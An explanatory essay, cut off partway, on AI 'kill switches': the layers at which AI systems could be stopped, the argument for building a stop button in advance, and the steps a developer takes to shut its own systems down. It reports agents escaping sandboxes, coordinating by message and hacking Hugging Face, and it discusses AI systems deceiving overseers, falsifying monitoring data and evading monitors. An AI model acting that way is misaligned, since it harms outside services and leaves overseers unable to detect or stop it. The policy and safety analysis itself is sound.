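# Whether a stop button for advanced AI can be built later if it is not available now

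## What a stop button for AI would have to stop

A stop button for artificial intelligence (AI) is any prepared arrangement of technology, authority and procedure for stopping AI systems quickly. Politicians and journalists mostly call it a "kill switch", after the switches that cut off machines on a factory floor. Refineries and chemical plants have standard equipment that halts a process when conditions become dangerous, but AI has nothing as simple.

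Politicians took up the idea again in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) covers. In November, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

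Many supporters also claim that the button must exist before anyone needs it, because nobody could build it afterwards. This can mean that building it later would be impossible, would take longer than the emergency allows, or would only cost more. Which of these is true depends on what the button has to stop. A company that wants to cut off a misbehaving purchasing program and a researcher who wants to end the development of stronger AI worldwide may both ask for a stop button, but they need almost entirely different things.

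### How a frontier model exists and runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, produced at very large cost by a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The newest at the start of December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*. Developers train such a model with software that processes enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Pretraining, the stage that gives the model its basic abilities, takes the most time and money (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

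Training produces the weights, the numbers that the model has learned. They are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others guard theirs; Anthropic, for instance, now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of machines to make the weights harder to steal.

Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that a developer needs much more compute to train a model than to serve it. Many small, inconspicuous sites could therefore run a system that only a few large ones could have trained, so a ban on training has fewer and more conspicuous targets than an attempt to stop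 a model from running anywhere. Neither measure can replace the other, because existing models would still work after all training ended, and a developer that closed its service would still have the weights on its disks.

A popular model also runs in many places at once. The developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, each of which handles part of the traffic. The Indian Express (2026) notes that this infrastructure spans data centres around the world, with backup systems that keep it running during an outage. Engineers built in this redundancy to make the service reliable, but it also leaves the service with no single off switch.

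AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions, complicate matters further. A program gives the model a task, and the model's output names an action, such as sending an email or running code. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. To act in outside services, the agent needs credentials such as passwords, access tokens or API keys, which are strings of characters that a service uses to recognise a program as an authorised user.

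The model, the program around it and the services it acts on may run on three sets of machines with three different owners. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separate where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A hypothetical case in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* shows why this separation matters for stopping an agent. An agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and then somebody stops the agent. The payment may still go through, and the business has to find out whether it is pending, completed or can still be cancelled.

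### Four targets

The smallest thing people want to stop is one agent or one session. If a firm's purchasing agent starts paying invoices it should not, for example, the IT department can revoke its credentials. Tools for this are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the design principle of placing the control outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override or disable it. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that its stop order holds even against an agent that tries to evade it.

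A larger target is one model everywhere its developer serves it. Suppose a developer learns that its new model is helping strangers break into banks, and withdraws it from its app and from all business customers the same afternoon. This may be easier than it sounds. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough, and that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial". But this would not stop a downloaded or stolen copy running on somebody else's machines.

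Stopping everything one developer runs goes further, because developers also run models that the public never sees. A company might do this if it found intruders in the software that manages its servers, shutting down every model, public and internal, and every training run until its engineers regained control. The July incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so withdrawing products from sale would not have affected it. Most company pauses are much narrower. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would postpone the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, he acknowledged that smaller internal research would continue.

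Finally, some people want to stop frontier development worldwide. For instance, the United States and China might agree that nobody will train a more powerful model for ten years. This would be a halt, which stops several developers or countries at once from training or using advanced AI, rather than a shutdown of a particular running system. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes such a proposal, which more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Today's models would stay in service under that plan, so a halt could succeed completely without shutting down any running system.

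A halt also needs far more preparation than a shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists, among other items, agreed thresholds for capability and training compute, criteria for which data centres need monitoring, and controls in those data centres or in the chips themselves. One country cannot supply all this alone. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, one reason the British government gave for rejecting a kill-switch amendment in Parliament was that blocking access to models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them elsewhere. Vermeer, who considers the local switch trivial, calls stopping AI on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

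### Layers and their owners

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, provides the most useful classification of ways to shut down running AI systems. It sorts the possible interventions by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or firms with technical control over the switch, who need not be the developer or owner of the AI.

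Every level, physical or digital, allows both precise and blunt actions. On the network, somebody can block a single IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or cut the connections between many machines. In the physical infrastructure, somebody can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

Colgan and colleagues, who study the American case, arrange a similar set of actions as a ladder. It starts with monitoring and ends with cutting the electricity, which they consider the least precise and costliest step, and for each rung they name who would have to act and how the action might fail. Their ladder does not include controls inside chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one: thousands of small circuits across each chip, which let it work only if it has recently received authorisation. The design relies on permission that expires because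 nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Put together, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Example of a stop | Who could carry it out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Revoke an agent's credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that no human knows about |
| Software | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
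| Network | Cut a facility's connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, firms that rent out data-centre space | One missed path keeps the system online |
| Data centre | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Data centre | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |
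| Hardware | Let a chip's authorisation lapse | Whoever issues the authorisation | Chips without the mechanism keep working |

The developer controls only the entries at the top of this table. Anyone who wants to stop a system lower down has to find the right owner first. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an order would have to specify where the incident originates, the least disruptive intervention or combination of interventions that would halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

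These questions are easy to answer when a criminal misuses a commercial model through the developer's own service, because the developer can block the user's address or access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, it may be impossible to tell even where it came from. The response may then need several broad interventions at once, which would hurt bystanders. Switching off a data centre, for example, also switches off everything else running there, so an owner with no narrower option has good reason to hesitate.

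Much of the missing preparation is routine work, such as inventories of credentials, contact lists and agreements about who calls whom. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer" of making such a system work. The evidence suggests that this part of a stop button could still be built after an incident, but that writing the policies would take too long to help during one that lasts hours.

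### Who can stop a system, who may, and who will

Whether an AI system gets stopped depends on more than the technical capability to stop it. It also depends on who has the authority to order a stop, which comes from law, contract or ownership, and on whether people decide to use that capability and authority. The system itself may also work against the attempt.

A utility has the capability to cut a data centre's power by disconnecting the line that feeds it, at least until the backup generators start. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and legally. An official convinced that the system must be stopped could therefore lack both the means to disconnect it and the legal power to make the utility do so.

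Newsom's panel made separate recommendations about the ability to shut a model down and the authority to order it. It would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and it would let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to act. Developers often already have contractual authority to cut off their own services. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, let the company suspend a customer's access to any or all of its services if the law prohibits providing them. Authority is less clear when a business buys software that contains an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can press the button.

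Somebody then has to press the button. Vermeer doubts that companies would, "even in a simple case where it's trivial to build one", because a shutdown would hurt them competitively and disrupt their operations. Anthropic's postponed training run is weak evidence against him, because delaying a future model by six weeks hurts a company less than switching off a product that customers are using. OpenAI has tried to make part of the decision in advance. Axios reports that after an alert about a dangerous agent, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they hesitate, the agent is therefore paused instead of left running.

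Cutting the power to a chip stops any model running on it, whether or not the model is willing to be shut down. But Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could keep people from deciding to cut the power, even if the breaker still worked. It might persuade, deceive or coerce those who would order the shutdown, or supply falsified monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to order one.

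Lawmakers have not yet settled most of this. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it "dangerously unclear" in lawmakers' plans who would activate a stop button, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. At the end of 2026, companies can stop many of their own agents, and a developer can switch off a model on servers it controls. The federal bill is in committee, and California has recommendations but no statute. There are early versions of chips that need a licence to run, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round the controls. Building such controls into AI chips generally could take years.

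## The argument for building it in advance, premise by premise

An escaped agent can do its damage within days, long before anyone could build controls into AI chips. The case for preparing a stop button in advance begins with this mismatch, but it also needs several other claims, which supporters rarely set out together. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. People may need to stop an AI system, or AI development generally, at short notice.
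2. The building time (from the decision to create a stop button to the day it works) is longer than the warning time (from the first sign that persuades people to act to the moment after which a stop no longer works).
3. Building a stop button gets harder as AI systems spread and improve.
4. A mechanism that people build now would still work when they need it.
5. Building it now costs little compared with the harm it may prevent.

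### Who argues this, and in what words

ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, was already calling for a stop button when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the button as "less a physical 'switch' and more a set of safety procedures and protocols". Each company would have one for its own systems. Governments would have another, so that a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency could stop several companies at once. There could also be an international one. A world leader who learned that a system trained with a certain amount of compute was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and everyone would shut down the systems near that level.

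The group wants AI shutdown drills modeled on the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which operators still test with a message every hour. It suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalizing companies that do not comply. Regulators would learn whether the right people answer, whether they accept the order, and how long the services take to stop and restart. They would learn much less about a system that resists or a copy on a stranger's computer, because a drill reaches only operators who cooperate.

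In 2026 ControlAI worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, to turn part of this into law. Sobel's amendment (2026), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, when a compromised network posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out the minister's orders, provide secure channels for receiving them and hold regular emergency exercises, though the text does not specify their frequency or length. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Sobel called the gap between "our preparedness" and the threats from cyberattacks and superintelligent AI "untenable", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The group also supports the American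 AI Kill Switch Act. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, its US director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a common sense action" but added that more work is needed to address the risk of extinction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if companies build superhuman AI with today's methods, is more concerned with development worldwide. By an "off switch" it means the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt dangerous AI development if it chose to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues for starting immediately because the work "could take years". MIRI also wants the halt, but it points out that governments could build the off switch without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. Its representative Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wanted to build the capability "to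 have the option" and that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca.

Some campaigners use similar premises to reach a stronger conclusion, that development should stop now instead of after years of preparation. They argue that nobody knows how near the danger is, and that an agreement between the United States, China and the rest of the world would take a long time to negotiate, while AI companies get richer and more chips go into service. Their argument depends heavily on premises 2 and 3 but less on premise 4, because a stop used immediately does not have to survive years of technical change first.

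### How much support each premise has

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is one researcher's personal judgement, and it is not an estimate of the chance that people will need a stop button. A stop button might be useful in a much smaller emergency, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face, and it might not help in some of the cases where AI would kill everyone.

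The evidence on premise 2 depends on which system has to be stopped. Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to halt agents with existing procedures, but not to pass a law or put new circuits into chips. If the dangerous system belongs to another company, ControlAI thinks that reaching and persuading the right people could take hours, days or longer. MIRI says there is no guarantee of any warning before a calamity.

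However, OpenAI overhauled its response system within about two months of the July breach, too late for that incident but perhaps in time for the next. Premise 2 therefore matters most for an emergency from which people cannot recover. If several recoverable incidents come first, people have a chance to build a stop button after each one, provided they recognise it as a warning.

Warning signs may not persuade anyone to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and similar resources. When nobody knows how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so people overfish even where laws exist to prevent it. A company with a profitable model would have a similar incentive to describe an ambiguous incident as a testing error. The time available to build a stop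 button starts only when a sign has persuaded somebody to act.

MIRI's researchers provide the clearest support for premise 3. They consider control of AI chips very promising today because the supply chain is brittle, but expect it to become much less promising if the supply chain expands before anyone acts. Even if the hardware gets harder to track, designing a good mechanism may get easier, because engineers know more about how agents escape than they did a year ago and have early versions of chips that need authorisation.

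Premise 4 has the weakest support. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. It also reports tests of the AI monitoring that Anthropic uses to detect sabotage. In ten trials with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. A stop button that relies on such a monitor would often receive no signal, and future systems may be harder to monitor. Even a national mechanism that works as designed may not stop the same model from running abroad, as the British government objected.

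Premise 5 is that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology, which MIRI calls uncontroversial. Most people would probably agree, but that doesn't settle which downsides they should accept to gain this ability. One is that somebody could abuse the button. MIRI accepts that any safe path probably puts control of AI into fewer hands, which could help an authoritarian government entrench itself. It considers this risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and more severe if one country gains a decisive lead first.

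### Three readings of "it cannot be built later"

On the strongest reading, no amount of time or money would produce a working stop button later. On a weaker reading, people could build one, but not before the emergency was over. On the weakest, they could build it in time, but doing so might take more money, cause more disruption or intrude more on people's affairs than building it now.

Every reading needs premises 1, 4 and 5. If nobody will need the button, if it will not last, or if it costs more than it is worth, there is no reason to build it now. The readings differ in what they need from premises 2 and 3:

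| Reading | Building time exceeds warning time (premise 2) | Building gets harder (premise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible later | Not needed, because no warning would be long enough | Needed in a strong form: the difficulty becomes insurmountable |
| Too slow later | Needed | Helpful but not needed: the job may take just as long in 2030 as today |
| Costlier later | Not needed | Needed in a weak form: the price rises |

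Supporters sometimes switch, without saying so, between claiming that a late step would be nearly impossible, such as recalling a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and claiming that it would be too slow, such as drawing up a contact list after an agent has escaped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also by MIRI researchers, states that tracking chips will become more difficult with delay, and that regulating dangerous AI after its deployment will require "much more invasive measures, and may not be possible at all". But the paper also includes a plan for leaders who act only after substantial harm, so the researchers evidently do not consider every late start hopeless.

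### Collingridge's dilemma

Premise 3 is much older than the debate about AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it is still easy to change. Once the effects are apparent, the technology is often so embedded in society and the economy that it is hard to change. He called this the dilemma of control. His best-known formulation, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is that by the time people see the need for change, it "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". "Expensive" corresponds to the costlier reading and "time consuming" to the too-slow reading. Collingridge thought that control could also become impossible, but his dilemma does not depend on that.

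The early half of the dilemma counts against supporters of an early stop button, who emphasise the later half. A designer who starts now does not know what people will need to stop and may build the wrong thing. For example, ControlAI's early proposal for an international button would identify dangerous systems by the compute used to train them. TIME reports that in June 2025 a group of experts advising California described a shift towards models that also improve when given more time to work on a problem. A button based only on training compute would miss some of that improvement.

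The American AI Kill Switch Act may have a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. July's breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill appears to leave out the incident that prompted it. A critic could cite this as proof that lawmakers do not yet understand what they are regulating. But the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so a supporter could blame the gap on haste, which is a reason to prepare before the next incident.

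*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and concludes that its most extreme form, in which control is always hopeless, is false. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started cleaning them up, but they did catch up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Supporters of an early stop button fear that kind of damage from AI, so the historical record is reassuring only about harms from which society can recover.

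The article also helps explain why some technologies are easier to control. Nuclear power is complex and can fail catastrophically, but it involves a small number of facilities with technically competent operators, who can add several layers of safeguards. Managing risk has been harder for what the article calls "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". The few large sites that can train a frontier model resemble nuclear plants, while a model downloaded to thousands of private machines is much closer to the diffuse case, so acting late would probably do more harm there.

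### When waiting is worth something

Economists have studied the related problem of when to make a choice that nobody can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) uses the example of developing a natural area. If people preserve a wilderness this year, they can still build on it next year, but once they have built on it they cannot restore it. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an additional value, because the new information is useful only while both choices remain open. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

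Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book. A firm may do well to postpone building a factory it expects to be profitable, because next year's information might show that the factory would lose money. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two approaches relate.

Whether this favours an early stop button depends on which choice people cannot undo. They cannot recall model weights that anyone may download, and they would struggle to retrieve millions of chips. Letting AI spread without a stop button therefore resembles building on the wilderness, while people who build a button early can still decide later to do without it. But building the button may be irreversible too, because chip makers cannot recover what they spend on a mechanism that turns out to be useless, and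 governments may be reluctant to give up emergency powers. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible, so the theory can support either acting early or waiting.

The case for waiting is weaker where learning depends on building. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided about development. Some information about AI does arrive this way, such as news of an incident or of a model's new abilities. But someone has to set up an emergency procedure and try it to find out whether a data-centre operator would obey an order within ten minutes.

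California provides an example of waiting. UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches* recounts that in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that included mechanisms for stopping advanced models. The experts he then appointed warned in June 2025 that the opportunity to govern AI effectively "may not remain open indefinitely". According to TIME, they still avoided a shutdown requirement and preferred whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so that lawmakers could first learn how the technology behaves.

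California's November 2026 report recommends emergency shutdown powers. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. By waiting, the state gained evidence it lacked in 2024, including the July breach. But it also went more than two years without a shutdown requirement, while developers released more models that run on independent outside servers. The report acknowledges that models already on those servers are hard to disable.

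### A worked model

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. All the numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The model uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that people will need a stop button.
- e is the chance that a mechanism built early works when they need it.
- q is the chance that a mechanism begun at the warning is ready in time and works.
- L is the loss that a successful stop avoids.
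- c is the extra cost of building now instead of waiting.

Building now avoids an expected loss of p × e × L, and waiting avoids p × q × L. People should therefore build now if the difference is greater than the extra cost:

p(e − q)L > c

Suppose that p is 0.05, e is 0.6, L is 1,000 and c is 10. The answer then depends on how likely a late start is to succeed:

| q | Expected benefit of building now, p(e − q)L | Benefit minus the cost of 10 | Better choice |
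|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | Build now |
| 0.3 | 15 | 5 | Build now |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | No difference |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | Wait |

Two people can agree about the danger, the stakes and the cost of building a stop button, yet disagree about building it now because one thinks a late start would work half the time and the other thinks 30%. This probability, q, depends partly on the chance of a persuasive warning. If such a warning comes in 60% of emergencies and late builders then succeed half the time, q is 0.3. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about the engineering and still favour building now because they expect no warning.

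If the premise means that the button would be impossible to build later, q is zero. If it means that building later would be too slow, q only has to be lower than e. If it means only that building later would cost more, q equals e and the expected benefit is zero, so building now makes sense only if c is negative. This condition is hard to meet, because people who wait pay for the button only if they turn out to need it. With a 5% chance of need, the later price must be more than 20 times the present one. The multiple would be smaller if false alarms also led people to build, but for a rare emergency a higher price later is a weak reason to start now.

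Many supporters have human extinction in mind, which makes L enormous. If L is 1,000,000, an early button that raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point has an expected benefit of 50, well above the cost of 10. The cost of construction then hardly matters. But a large L also magnifies mistakes. If an early button made operators complacent and slightly less likely to stop a dangerous system, the same calculation would give a large expected loss.

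So far the model has compared building now with waiting for an alarm. People could also wait a year and then decide. Suppose q is 0.3 and p is either 0.1 or zero. People consider both values of p equally likely now and will know which is right in a year. Building today has a net benefit of 5, as before. Suppose also that a tenth of the danger falls in the year of waiting. If the danger turns out to be real, the button's benefit is then 27 instead of 30, and subtracting 10 for building it leaves 17. If there is no danger, they don't build it, and the net benefit is zero. Waiting is therefore worth half of 17, or 8.5. That makes it better than building now, even though building now passed the earlier test.

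The advantage of waiting a year disappears once a third of the danger falls within that year. It also depends on learning something decisive in that time, because if the year's incidents were ambiguous, people would face the same decision with less time left.

### Building now and revising later

One answer to the fear of building the wrong thing is to build something now and correct it as people learn more. Collingridge similarly favoured choices that people could easily correct afterwards, and he did not expect better predictions to solve the dilemma.

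The model supports this, up to a point. So far it has treated an early button and a late effort as alternatives, but people with an early button can still improvise if it fails. Under the earlier assumption, waiting came out ahead when q was 0.5. If the two attempts fail independently, though, the chance that at least one works is 0.8. That is 0.3 higher than the chance of success from waiting, so the expected benefit is 15 and people should build now.

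Assuming independence probably overstates the combined chance, though, since a backup site abroad that defeats the early button would likely defeat an improvised one too. If the late effort worked only in cases where the early button would have worked, the combined chance would stay at 0.6 and the benefit at 5. Building now breaks even when the combined chance is 0.7.

People can also start with the cheap parts. Suppose contact lists and drills cost 2 and raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.56. Their expected benefit is 3, so they are worth having even if the full mechanism is not. Drills every six months, as ControlAI proposes, would show what needs fixing. Sobel's amendment would also require the government to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies.

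Some of this correction already happens. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some of them now have patches. Anthropic could not have learned about these weaknesses if it had postponed the system.

A company can correct a contact list in an afternoon, but a legislature must vote again to amend a law, and a chip's circuits can't be changed after it is made. Engineers could put more of the mechanism into software, which they can update, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that software controls may be easier to subvert than other kinds. The update channel that lets engineers repair a stop mechanism also gives an attacker or a capable AI system a way to disable it. Building now and revising later therefore works well for procedures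 and monitoring, but much less well for chips, where a design mistake could remain in service for years.

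## Stopping systems that run on a developer's own machines

A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows roughly where the model runs and can stop it without asking a government or a competitor. But a complete shutdown takes seven steps, and a team that misses one may think it has stopped a system that is still active.

### From the order to the confirmation

The developer first has to find every running copy. Copies that serve customers are fairly easy to find, because the software that distributes traffic among them needs their addresses. Others run in tests, in training and in researchers' own experiments, sometimes under names that only one team recognises. A business that uses several vendors' models has to search more widely. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point mentions phones, laptops and data-centre networks,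 and warns, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

The developer then stops inference, either by ending the programs that run the model or by refusing requests to them. An agent cannot choose its next action without the model's output, but code that it started earlier may keep running. In interim advice of August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that they should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on autonomous agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency warned that stopping the AI process may not be enough. It recommended controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the machines that run the model.

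Automatic recovery can undo a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that software engineers consider a "single point of failure" a devastating criticism of a design, and plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of their machines. In a large service, management software compares the number of running copies with the number engineers have requested, and replaces any that are missing. If staff end 500 copies without changing the requested number, the software starts 500 more. Staff therefore have to switch off the recovery software, or set the requested number to zero, before they end the copies, and do the same at every backup site.

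Revoking credentials stops an agent from acting through other services. The NCSC lists what an agent might hold, including API keys, permissions that a user has granted to a program, keys for logging in to remote machines, and open sessions. An open session may survive a change of password, so staff have to end it separately. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and making its credentials expire as soon as is practical. If ten agents and a payroll system share one key instead, revoking it also stops the payroll, so staff will probably want to discuss it first. A separate program can also add the credential to each request, so that the agent never sees it.

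Cutting network access catches some of what the earlier steps missed, such as a leftover script. This is quickest where the network blocks every connection that staff have not approved, which the NCSC recommends as the default where possible. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model running locally. Incident responders need a separate means of access, or they will lock themselves out along with the agent.

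None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Gulf News notes that if an agent has changed customer records, stopping it prevents further changes but does not correct the existing ones. Staff have to trace each action and contact whoever owns the affected system, which can take a lot of work. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

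Finally, the developer has to confirm that the shutdown worked. A dashboard that shows no activity is weak evidence, because connected services may still be processing earlier instructions. The NCSC advises keeping logs of network traffic and access as well as the agent's own records, and making them impossible to alter where practical. This caution is reasonable, since two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

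### What has to be ready

Staff can improvise some of these steps. For example, an engineer with the right access can end programs or disconnect a network without a written plan. The cleanup will always involve some improvisation, because nobody can list in advance all the outsiders an agent might affect.

A developer needs to prepare its inventory of agents and its management of credentials before an incident. If a team starts listing its agents only during the incident, the agents may be starting new programs or collecting new passwords while the team counts them. Central management of credentials lets one person cancel all of an agent's access, but moving hundreds of programs onto such a system can take months. A developer that rents servers also needs a contract with the cloud provider that states which employees can order servers cut off, whom they call at night and how quickly the provider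 must act. Drills show whether the phone numbers work and whether the recovery software stays off.

In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The August advice adds that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to intervene, and allow night and weekend runs only once the controls have proved effective.

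In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation lacked a tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, and its respondents mostly use AI systems that others develop. But even if the true figure is well below 79%, many firms would be trying their stop procedure for the first time in an emergency.

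### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's experience helps show how late a developer can add these measures, because the company had to add them in public. During internal cybersecurity tests, its agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Some of their tasks may have had no solution. The agents got out, shared discoveries and searched other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. The dates below come from that account and from Hugging Face's timeline, which Dubach relays on a personal website.

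| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team opens an incident without knowing how much the agents are communicating |
| July 8 | OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, and the agents regain internet access |
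| July 9 | The agents take their first recorded action in the campaign against outside systems |
| July 11 | They enter the systems on which Hugging Face runs its service |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19 | An alert reaches OpenAI's security team, which begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

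Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

The alert came ten days into the campaign, after Hugging Face had already contained it, so OpenAI's ability to stop its own models did not help Hugging Face. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents worked for another six days on OpenAI's internal networks, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster (a large group of connected computers). OpenAI took far longer to discover that there was something to stop than to stop the tests, so people who consider a local shutdown trivial have a point only about the last step.

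The July 5 response also shows why the procedure should include confirmation. The security team removed exposed credentials and blocked one route to greater access. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and the agents were back by July 8. The team had fixed the problems it knew about, but the people in charge did not know what their colleagues had noticed in May.

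Poor monitoring was not limited to OpenAI. In *Control, ownership, perspective*, Martin discusses three cases in which agents hacked without being told to, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody was watching in real time in any of the three cases, and he doubts that an observer could necessarily have stopped the agents.

### What OpenAI added afterwards

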